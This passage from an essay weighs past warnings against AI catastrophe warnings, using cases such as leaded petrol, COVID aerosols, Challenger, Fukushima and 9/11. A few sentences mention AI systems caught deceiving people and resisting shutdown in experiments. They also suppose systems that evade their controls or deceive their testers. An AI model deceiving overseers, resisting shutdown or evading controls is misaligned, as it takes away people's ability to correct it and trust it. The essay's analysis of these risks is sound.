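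Meanwhile, the United States had begun to use less lead in petrol, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed from 1975. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. Kehoe's theory that most of this lead was natural could not explain this fall. In 1985 the government ordered the lead content of leaded petrol cut by about 90%, and it banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

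Needleman writes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998) that it took 2 years to put lead into petrol and 60 years to get it out. The sociologist Michael McFarland and his colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or nearly three points each.

### The coronavirus in the air

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that COVID-19 was not airborne. It told people that the virus spreads on contaminated surfaces and in large droplets, which soon fall to the ground. Four days later, Lidia Morawska, an air-quality scientist at Queensland University of Technology, sent WHO a petition from 36 experts who thought that people could also catch the virus by inhaling aerosols, particles small enough to float in the air. *COVID-19 and Airborne Transmission* (Morawska, Bahnfleth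 and colleagues, 2023), the petitioners' own account, describes an uncomfortable video call in which WHO's team and invited experts seemed determined to reject their arguments. WHO's written reply described airborne spread as "predominantly opportunistic" and mainly limited to certain medical procedures.

The group then wrote an open letter and invited others to sign. Two journals rejected it before a third published it on 6 July. By then it had 239 signatories from 32 countries, in fields from virology to building engineering, according to QUT's *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril* (2020).

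Nobody knows whether these scientists were a minority of the relevant experts. Morawska and colleagues say the quick support for the letter demonstrated consensus, but they had chosen whom to invite and asked people to sign only if they agreed. Like the 2023 statement on AI, the letter shows that many qualified people held a view, but not what share of the field they made up. The signatories may have been a majority of aerosol scientists and a small minority of those who write hospital guidance on infection.

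One journal's reviewer argued for rejecting the letter because cases were falling in many countries that had taken no measures against spread over several metres. The reviewer inferred that the virus travelled mainly by contact and perhaps by large droplets. But those countries had also kept people at home, and warm weather had drawn people outdoors. Both would reduce infection through shared indoor air too, so the inference was weak.

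In *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) trace WHO's original position to the American health official Charles Chapin. In 1910 Chapin challenged the old belief that bad air spreads most diseases, and argued that infection through the air was very unlikely. His view became the standard one. Doctors saw that people mostly caught respiratory diseases at close range and took this as proof that large droplets spread them. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who exhales them, so the observation fits both explanations. Doctors even thought tuberculosis spread through droplets until researchers demonstrated airborne spread in 1962.

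Jimenez and colleagues include many of the people who had warned WHO, so their history is partly told by the side that proved right. They also mention more practical reasons for resistance, such as the cost of better ventilation and a shortage of protective masks.

Outbreaks in poorly ventilated rooms did much to change opinion. After one choir practice in Washington State in March 2020, 53 of the 61 people present had confirmed or probable COVID-19. The two papers record the stages in which WHO changed its position.

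| Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is not airborne, except during certain medical procedures |
| 7 July 2020 | There is "evidence emerging" of airborne spread |
| 9 July 2020 | Airborne spread is a possible route, described with less certainty than droplets |
| 30 April 2021 | Spread through aerosols is important (without the word "airborne") |
| December 2021 | Airborne spread matters at both short and long range |

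The first concession came about three months after the petition, and a clear statement took almost 21 months. Part of the dispute was over the word "airborne", which in medicine usually referred to infection over long distances, while aerosol scientists used it for anything a person inhales from the air. WHO's 2024 *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* acknowledges that such differences may have contributed to confusion and misleading information. *Global health groups propose new terminology for pathogens*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the experts settled on the phrase "through the air".

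Morawska and colleagues concede that nobody will know how many lives faster recognition would have saved. Jimenez and colleagues point to time and money wasted on disinfecting surfaces and plastic screens. The strongest outside support comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in March 2026. It calls Britain's initial guidance on infection in hospitals flawed because it failed to properly consider airborne spread, and recommends that future guidance treat every plausible route of transmission as possible until there is enough evidence against it.

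### Why continental drift and ulcers are poorer comparisons

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when evidence from the sea floor convinced them. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, while other doctors blamed stress and acid. Both cases show that a scientific majority can be wrong for years, but in neither case was the minority warning of harm.

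Geologists who doubted Wegener put nobody in danger by waiting for better evidence. The delay in accepting Marshall and Warren's explanation of ulcers did hurt patients, who could have had antibiotics sooner, so that case is somewhat closer to a warning about AI. But Marshall and Warren were offering a cure that they could test on people who were already ill, and they didn't need anyone to give up a profitable product or a useful technology before there was proof. People who warn of a future harm usually do need others to make that kind of sacrifice. If others act in time, the harm may never appear, and sceptics can say that it never would have.

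### How far warnings about AI resemble the four cases

In each case, the people who gave the warning could explain how the harm came about, and others could test that explanation by measurement. If they were right, chlorine should turn up where ozone was disappearing, more X-rays should mean more cancer, old ice should hold less lead than new ice, and people should catch COVID-19 across a badly ventilated room. People outside the original group then found supporting evidence, including some, like Doll, who had previously disagreed.

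Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe also describe a mechanism. Developers might accidentally give a very capable system the wrong goals, and the system might then deceive people or resist being switched off in order to reach those goals. Experimenters have tested parts of this and caught AI systems doing both in artificial situations. These results are evidence that the early steps are possible. They don't show how likely a system is to become powerful enough to disempower humanity and then do so, which is the step many sceptics doubt.

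Of the four warnings, the one about ozone is the most like the warning about AI, because Molina and Rowland also predicted a danger that nobody had yet seen. But they could work from reaction rates measured in laboratories. One of their less certain numbers, the strength of ultraviolet light at 30 kilometres, might have been wrong by a factor of two or three. AI researchers disagree far more widely about the chance of extinction, and nobody has a laboratory measurement that would narrow the range. With X-rays, lead and the coronavirus, researchers could count people who had already been harmed. Nobody could correct AI policy after human extinction, so evidence about the risk will have to come from smaller failures and from experiments.

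Financial interests also differ in the AI case. Kehoe spoke for the companies that sold lead, and DuPont made CFCs. But the heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, even though it could lead to restrictions on their products.

Many more researchers worry about AI than worked on Stewart's small team, but their numbers support their case less than one might expect. Larger and better studies vindicated Stewart, which more signatures would not have done.

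The four cases also had fairly clear remedies. Manufacturers could use other gases in spray cans, hospitals could use ultrasound, refiners could make petrol without lead, and people could open windows. The UK inquiry's rule, to assume a plausible danger is real until there is enough evidence against it, works well when the precaution is as easy as opening a window. It is harder to apply to AI, because some of the proposed precautions would be far more burdensome.

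## Insider warnings ignored before disasters

The scientists who warned about ozone and lead published their evidence, so others could check it. People inside a company or a government often see evidence that outsiders can't. If their superiors don't act on their warnings, the public may not learn of them until an inquiry after the disaster.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for NASA, had advised against launching.

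Engineers were worried about launching Challenger in the cold. The forecast was 26°F (−3°C), and the rubber O-rings had never flown below 53°F (12°C). After the 53°F flight, in January 1985, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had found "jet black" grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. Rubber also stiffens in the cold, and Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that sealing the gap with it would be like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

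On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. NASA's George Hardy said he was appalled by the advice but wouldn't launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made Thiokol's final decision to recommend a launch.

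The officials who could have stopped the countdown never heard about this argument. Soon after the call, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to discuss bad weather in the booster recovery area. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he thought his own level of management had settled the matter. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known what the engineers knew.

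### Normalisation of deviance

Since 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no back-up whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a flight damaged a second ring as well as the first, Mulloy formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Aldrich told the presidential commission that the booster team had not logged O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the reports that should have alerted him did not exist.

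The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. A part behaves in a way its designers did not intend. Engineers acknowledge the risk, examine the damage, find that it is within a margin of safety and accept it. The shuttle then flies and returns safely, which seems to confirm their judgement. When slightly worse damage appears, people compare it with what they accepted last time rather than with the original design.

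The night before the launch, Thiokol's managers reasoned that an O-ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst previous case and still seal. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, rejected this kind of argument. The rings were not supposed to erode, so the erosion was a sign that engineers didn't understand the joint. They therefore couldn't treat the remaining material as a safety margin.

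The presidential commission concluded that the waivers had come at the expense of safety and that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please a major customer. But Vaughan thought that NASA's managers had largely followed the rules and sincerely believed the joint was safe enough. Boisjoly's testimony gives her some support, since he said that laboratory tests had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal temperatures. If the strongest critic of this launch had also grown used to damaged seals, replacing a few managers would not have solved the problem. The public had grown used to shuttle flights too. The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* recalls that the three big American broadcast networks had stopped showing launches live.

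### Having to prove that something is dangerous

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA before a launch that its boosters were ready, but that night the engineers had to convince NASA that the boosters were not. Lund testified, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Feynman pointed out that no such proof was possible, since most of the joints did hold on the day of the disaster.

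Rudner's point about drugs and belt buckles applies here too. If losing the shuttle and its crew would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 1,000. The engineers therefore needed to show only that the risk might be higher than that. Thiokol had at first suggested waiting just until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy feared that a permanent 53°F rule could delay launches until April, but NASA could have postponed this launch without adopting the rule.

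NASA's managers had some reason to ask for better evidence. Gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to explain everything. Boisjoly admitted he couldn't quantify the danger. His colleague Allan McDonald told the presidential commission that the data were not conclusive but showed "things going in the wrong direction".

The engineers had a stronger case than they realised. On the call, people had mostly compared damaged flights with one another, which hid the pattern. Investigators later counted the undamaged flights too. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

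### The wave that TEPCO calculated

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had an estimate of how high a tsunami could be at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, but it still didn't act. In 2002 a Japanese government panel had concluded that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the deep-sea trench off the country's north-eastern coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO applied this finding to the plant. They took a model of the earthquake behind a deadly 1896 tsunami, moved it south to Fukushima, and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea, and the plant's defences allowed for a wave of about 6 metres.

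That June the engineers presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division. In July he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question before TEPCO built anything. TEPCO did not report the figure to the nuclear regulator until 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant and knocked out its power, and three reactors melted down.

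Having experts check a surprising calculation is sensible, but the reactors kept running behind the old defences in the meantime. By asking for more study, TEPCO in effect accepted the risk. It could have taken cheap temporary precautions while it waited.

The 2008 calculation was one of several warnings. Greenpeace International's *Lessons from Fukushima* reports that in 2007 a TEPCO team put the chance of a tsunami of at least 6 metres at 10% over 50 years, or about 1 in 475 each year. This figure is less damning than it sounds, because Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power and a 6-metre wave would not have reached the reactor buildings. The report also describes a warning from a Japanese nuclear safety organisation that a 15-metre wave could cut off all power to reactors about the size of Fukushima's.

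NAIIC, the commission that Japan's parliament set up to investigate the accident, called it "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. But Japanese courts acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, and the verdict became final in 2025. In a separate case in 2022, the Supreme Court reasoned that a sea wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out, because the real earthquake was much larger than the one used in the calculation. That is a fair point about the wall, but TEPCO could also have made rooms watertight or put emergency generators on higher ground, and those measures depend less on predicting the wave's exact size.

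### Too many warnings before 11 September

The US government received many warnings before al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, recounts that the president's daily intelligence briefings included more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden between January and the attacks. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, wrote on 28 June that signs of a coming attack "had reached a crescendo".

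Most of the reports pointed to targets abroad. The briefing of 6 August was the first devoted to a possible attack inside the United States. President George W. Bush recalled being heartened that the FBI, the domestic investigation agency, had 70 investigations under way. The commission found no sign that he and his top advisers discussed the possibility again before the attack.

Junior officials had more specific clues. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, but the managers he addressed didn't see the memo until after the attacks. In August officials in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying and wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. When an agent at FBI headquarters complained that the Minnesota office was trying to get people worked up, a supervisor in that office agreed and said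 he was trying to keep a hijacker from crashing an airliner into the World Trade Center. The headquarters agent told him that wouldn't happen.

The CIA had known since early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member who later became one of the September 11 hijackers, had a US visa. The FBI didn't start looking for him there until late August 2001. It assigned the search to one agent, who had never followed a counter-terrorism lead, and gave him 30 days to open a case.

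The 9/11 Commission found a gap in how the agencies had divided the work. The foreign intelligence agencies watched for attacks overseas, and the domestic ones waited for evidence of terrorists already settled in the United States, so nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it. Officials also misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence with criminal investigators, and so kept experienced agents out of the search for Mihdhar.

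The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had described a similar problem in *Pearl Harbor*, her study of Japan's surprise attack on the United States in 1941. According to the publisher's summary, clues to the attack were spread across several agencies, and some were lost in the "noise" of signals that pointed elsewhere. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a later chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, quotes her observation that a signal is always "crystal clear" after the event.

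Clarke testified that warnings of terrorism numbered in the tens of thousands and probably the hundreds of thousands. Even skilled analysts struggle with so many. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 warnings arrive and ten of them concern real plots. If analysts flag 90% of those ten and only 1% of the rest, they will flag nine real warnings and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged warnings will be real.

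Stricter analysts would flag fewer false plots but also miss more real ones. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which models such decisions, treats this trade-off as the central problem of warning. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that planners who count on an unambiguous warning gain a false sense of security.

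The 9/11 Commission suggested that agencies should decide in advance which signs to look for. The government's Counterterrorist Center had never worked out how terrorists might use an airliner as a weapon. If it had, the commission argued, it might have listed flight training on large jets as a sign, and the reports from Phoenix and Minnesota would have matched it. Analysts at the US aviation regulator had considered a suicide hijacking in 1999 but judged it unlikely, because it would give hijackers no chance to negotiate for the release of prisoners.

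Even so, a better system might not have stopped the attacks. The 9/11 Commission could not establish that the alarming reports of that summer were connected to this plot. The Phoenix agent was more worried about bombs on aircraft than about suicide pilots, and the commission thought acting on his memo would not have exposed the plot.

### Born, Rajan and the dismissal of the messenger

Before the 2008 financial crisis, two officials warned openly of danger, and powerful people heard them. Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator. She was concerned about derivatives that banks sold to one another privately. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. No regulator could see who owed what to whom. In May 1998 Born published a paper asking whether this private market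 needed new rules.

The Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the stock-market regulator publicly objected the same day. Their one serious argument was that merely raising the question could cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. In September a heavily indebted hedge fund with huge derivatives positions nearly collapsed, and banks had to rescue it. This was the kind of danger Born had described, but Congress still barred her agency for six months from making new rules. In 2000, after she had left, Congress exempted most of the market from regulation.

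Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented his paper *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* to a gathering of central bankers in August 2005. He argued that fund managers and bankers earned large rewards for taking risks that would rarely go wrong but would be disastrous when they did. He warned that banks might stop lending to each other if they doubted one another's soundness. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise misguided.

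Born's critics also attacked her personally. Arthur Levitt, who ran the stock-market regulator in 1998, later said people had told him that she was stubborn and unreasonable, and he came to regret opposing her. Born's manner had no bearing on whether derivatives were dangerous, so complaints about it can't count against her warning. The objection about legal uncertainty did concern the effects of her proposal, and it deserved an answer.

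The official inquiry partly vindicated Born in 2011, when a majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that unregulated derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis. Four of the ten commissioners dissented. Neither Born nor Rajan had predicted the whole sequence of events, which began with bad American mortgages. Rajan had written that a catastrophic meltdown was more probable than before but still unlikely. The crisis shows that his concern was justified, but not that he should have given a meltdown a higher probability.

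### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

After leaving government, Richard Clarke wrote *Warnings* (2017) with R. P. Eddy, another former White House official. They wanted to help leaders recognise a "Cassandra", named after the figure in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. They studied people who had correctly warned of disasters, including a geologist who in 2009 raised the danger of a tsunami at Fukushima. They listed 24 features to look for in a warning, the people who must act on it, the person who gives it and the critics. The table gives some of these features.

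| What to examine | Some of the features | Can one judge them beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before; it sounds outlandish; experts wrongly agree that there is no danger | The first two, yes. Whether the experts are wrong is the question at issue |
| The decision-makers | No one is clearly responsible; the subject is too complex for them | Mostly |
| The person who warns | Proven expertise; reliance on data; anxiety; an off-putting manner | Mostly, but the last two are common among cranks |
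| The critics | A personal or professional stake; demands for more certainty; claims that now is not the time | Mostly, but a critic with a stake can be right |

Boisjoly fits these criteria well. He was an expert on the joint, he had photographs of the damage, and his critics demanded proof. But this is a weak test of the criteria, because Clarke and Eddy drew them from past warnings that, like his, had come true. Those cases can't show how often false warnings have the same features. Suppose 80% of people who give true warnings are anxious experts with data, and so are 60% of those who give false ones. Finding these traits would then multiply the odds that a warning is true by only 80/60, or about 1.3.

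Several features of a warning explain why people ignore it. An outlandish claim, for example, is easier to dismiss, but being outlandish doesn't make it more likely to be true. Clarke has a personal stake in the subject, since his own warnings went unheeded in 2001. Even he was surprised by the scale of the September 11 attacks. A week earlier, he had written to Rice, the national security adviser, asking her to imagine a day when terrorists had killed hundreds of Americans. The 9/11 Commission notes that he did not write "thousands".

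The criteria are more useful for choosing which warnings to investigate than for deciding which to believe. Expertise and data are the most valuable criteria because an outsider can check both before a disaster happens.

Clarke and Eddy also applied their criteria to warnings whose outcome they did not know, which is a fairer test. One warning was about a pandemic, and COVID-19 arrived within three years, although many public health experts had expected a pandemic eventually. Another came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has argued since the early 2000s that a superintelligent AI system could destroy humanity. His warning easily met two of the criteria, because an AI catastrophe has no precedent and sounds outlandish. It met the criterion of supporting data less well in 2017, when almost nobody had run experiments on whether AI systems would deceive people or resist control.

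### Warnings about systems that do not yet exist

Most of the insiders had evidence about a specific system or group of people. Boisjoly had examined the seals from earlier flights, TEPCO's engineers had calculated a tsunami height for one plant, and the FBI's agents had files on named men. Born and Rajan had less specific evidence, but the financial system they described already existed. The insiders' superiors or colleagues could have checked the evidence at the time, and inquiries could later use it to judge who should have acted.

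Warnings of AI catastrophe mostly concern systems that nobody has built. Boisjoly also had to extrapolate, from 53°F to 26°F, but for the same joint, so a few more cold tests might have settled the argument about the O-rings. Tests on today's AI systems can't settle what a future one will do.

It therefore matters what an AI company's employee is warning about. If she reports that a system her company has built deceived its testers, and that managers left this out of a safety report, she is in much the same position as Boisjoly, and an outside inspector could check the records. If she says that AI will probably cause human extinction, she may have useful knowledge from her job, but there may be no undisclosed record that would prove her right.

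AI companies can normalise deviance long before anyone knows whether the fear of catastrophe is justified. If a developer finds that a system sometimes evades its controls, releases it anyway and sees no disaster, the developer may come to treat such behaviour as normal. Developers could guard against this by writing down, before testing a system, which results would make them stop. A bad result would then be harder to dismiss because the previous system had done the same and nothing had gone wrong.

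## Minority warnings that proved wrong, and how often minorities are right

Inquiries begin with a disaster and work back to the people who saw it coming. Nobody holds one when a warning comes to nothing, so failed warnings are easier to forget, even though some of them did serious harm.

### The famines of the 1970s

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford University biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" (quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, 2026). A later version, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026), extended the prediction to the end of the 1980s.

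The hundreds of millions of famine deaths that Ehrlich predicted did not happen. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts fewer than 9 million famine deaths worldwide between 1970 and 2022. Even if "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million, Ehrlich was wrong by a factor of more than 20. He also predicted a substantial rise in the world's death rate, but it fell by a third between 1968 and 2023.

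Ehrlich had reasons for his fear. The world's population was growing at a record rate, and India had needed huge shipments of American grain after two bad harvests. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* calls his warnings overstated but plausible at the time and notes that some older scientists shared them. But farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting new high-yield wheat, and India's wheat harvest roughly doubled within a few years.

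Ehrlich wrote that no crash programme could stop the famines, so his prediction was wrong even if his warning prompted the efforts that prevented them.

Ehrlich called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". The journalist Charles Mann, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, says that governments and international organisations in those years tied health workers' pay in several countries to the number of contraceptive devices they inserted into women. In other countries, he says, officials sterilised millions of people, often by coercion. Ehrlich isn't solely to blame, since some of these programmes were older than his book (India's dated from 1952), but he lent them a scientist's authority.

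In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose $1,000 worth of five metals, and the loser would pay the inflation-adjusted change in their price over ten years. In 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. That sum implies a fall of 58%, although *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) puts the fall at 36%.

Simon was partly lucky to win the bet, which many people treat as proof that Ehrlich was wrong about scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, worked out who would have won the same bet at other times since 1900, and it was usually Ehrlich. According to *Was Julian Simon just lucky* (2021), a blog post on the published version of their study, Ehrlich would have won in 61.6% of 99 ten-year periods. Those periods overlap, so they contain only about ten separate decades of evidence.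 Metal prices are a poor test of Ehrlich's thinking, whichever way they move. His famine forecast, which failed, is a better test.

### Twelve children and a vaccine

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight linked the start of the symptoms to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The researchers did not claim in the paper to have proved a connection, but at a press conference Wakefield called for separate vaccines in place of the combined one.

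Alice Stewart had also relied on parents' memories when she linked X-rays to childhood cancer, but she compared sick children with healthy ones. Wakefield had no comparison group. British children get their first MMR dose soon after their first birthday, around the age when parents often notice the first signs of autism, so some parents would notice signs just after the injection even if the vaccine were harmless.

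A Danish study of more than half a million children, published in 2002, found that autism was no more common among those who had received the vaccine. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) reports that a few small studies supported Wakefield, while a series of large ones found no association. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004. In 2010 Britain's General Medical Council found him guilty of dishonesty and struck him off the medical register, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper. He had not told the journal that he was working for lawyers who were preparing to sue the vaccine's manufacturers. Wakefield denies wrongdoing.

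In England, the share of children vaccinated by the age of two fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. Hansen and Tickner play down the damage, noting that the rate was recovering and that a mumps outbreak mostly affected young adults who were too old for the MMR programme. Their point about mumps is fair, but measles was spreading continuously in Britain again by 2008. An outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 led to more than 1,000 reported cases and one death, and many of those who fell ill were teenagers whose parents had refused the vaccine during the scare.

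### Smoke over Kuwait

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, the astronomer Carl Sagan and several atmospheric scientists warned that if Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests across South Asia.

Their reasoning came from research on nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow a nuclear war. Black smoke absorbs sunlight, warms and rises. If it rises above the rain clouds, rain can't wash it out, and it may shade the ground for months. Sagan compared the danger to the eruption of Tambora in 1815, after which crops failed in Europe and North America.

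Iraqi troops did set fire to more than 600 wells, which burned for months. Near the Gulf the sky went dark at midday and the temperature dropped by several degrees. But South Asia's harvests did not fail. Scientists who flew through the smoke that spring found that nearly all of it stayed in the lower atmosphere, where clouds and rain removed it within days or weeks.

The warning depended on how high the smoke would rise, which researchers could measure, so its failure was clear within months. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Sagan described the warning as one of his mistakes. He was right, though, that height matters. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw gas and ash far above the clouds, and the world cooled by about half a degree the next year.

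### Colliders and the end of the Earth

In 1999, a new particle collider, the RHIC, was about to start up on Long Island. Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, asked in a letter to Scientific American whether it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts. People also worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of unusual matter that might convert everything they touched into more of it. Both fears returned before the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva in 2008, and Wagner sued in an American court to stop it.

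Physicists first answered that they expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed this radiation, so with that answer alone, the public would have had to trust an untested prediction.

They therefore added a second argument that didn't depend on it. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit planets and stars for billions of years, some with more energy than the LHC can produce. If such collisions could make something that destroys planets, many planets should have been destroyed already. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* used the Moon as evidence, since it has no atmosphere to shield it and still exists.

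This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas a collider could make a slow one that stayed. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) answered that cosmic rays would also have produced black holes that came to rest in the Earth or another body in space. Very dense stars could stop even those that would pass through a planet, and such stars have survived.

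The LHC has run at high energy since 2010 without harm. That is weaker evidence against Wagner's warning than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe the result if he had been right. For the same reason, people can only find that past warnings of human extinction were wrong. The evidence from the Moon and the stars is better because astronomers could have seen the damage there. Researchers who think advanced AI is safe have no comparable natural experiment.

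### The year 2000

Some warnings are hard to judge as right or wrong because people acted on them. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. In 1993 the Canadian programmer Peter de Jager, among others, warned that this could cause widespread failures, but many managers ignored the problem at first. By the late 1990s governments and companies were repairing their systems, at a cost usually estimated at about $300 billion or more worldwide.

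Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A few systems failed, including a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome test results.

A warning is a false alarm if the harm would not have come even had nobody acted, and we can't rerun the year 2000 without the repairs to check. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia spent far less and had little trouble. But those countries relied less on computers, and they benefited when software companies repaired products sold around the world. Most likely, some of the repairs prevented real failures and some of the money was wasted, but we can't tell how much of each.

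Warnings about AI could end in the same dispute if developers take expensive precautions and no catastrophe follows. The dispute would be easier to settle if people had recorded what went wrong in systems that lacked the precautions.

### Four false alarms out of 88, or 26 out of 26

Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms in a study for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators overreacted. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the suspected risk did not exist.

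| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | MMR vaccine |
| The critics considered too few of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

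The swine flu case began when twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because some recipients had developed a rare nerve disease. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of the disease and six deaths. The flu never came back. The experts Ford consulted had unanimously backed the programme, so this false alarm came from the majority. Earlier, a lone dissenter on an advisory committee had suggested a better plan, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the danger was clearer.

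Four out of 88 is less than 5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that regulators ignored. Their count can't support this conclusion, because they started with accusations of overreaction, many of them from a handful of books, and measured how often those accusations hold up. Measuring how often warnings are wrong would require starting with a list of warnings.

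Their definition also keeps the count low. Wakefield's claim doesn't count because no regulator withdrew the vaccine, even though parents acted on the claim and children caught measles. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 unsettled cases were false, the count would rise from 4 to 47. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier paper on the same 88 cases for labelling risks as real when nobody had demonstrated harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

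Another count reached the opposite result. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011), an unpublished manuscript, starts with 71 past alarms that Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong gathered from the literature and from experts' suggestions. They kept the 26 they considered similar to the alarm about climate change and judged that none of those forecasts had been accurate. They predicted that the climate alarm would prove false too.

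In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman disputed how Green and Armstrong had scored two of the 26 cases, both of which he knew well. He objected most strongly to their verdict on radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. They had scored the forecast that it causes lung cancer as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saves lives, but most experts think it kills thousands of Americans a year. Hansen and Tickner list radon as a real risk. With so much room for judgement, a count like this may reflect the choices of the people who selected and scored the cases more than the accuracy of warnings in general.

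### Remembered and forgotten warnings

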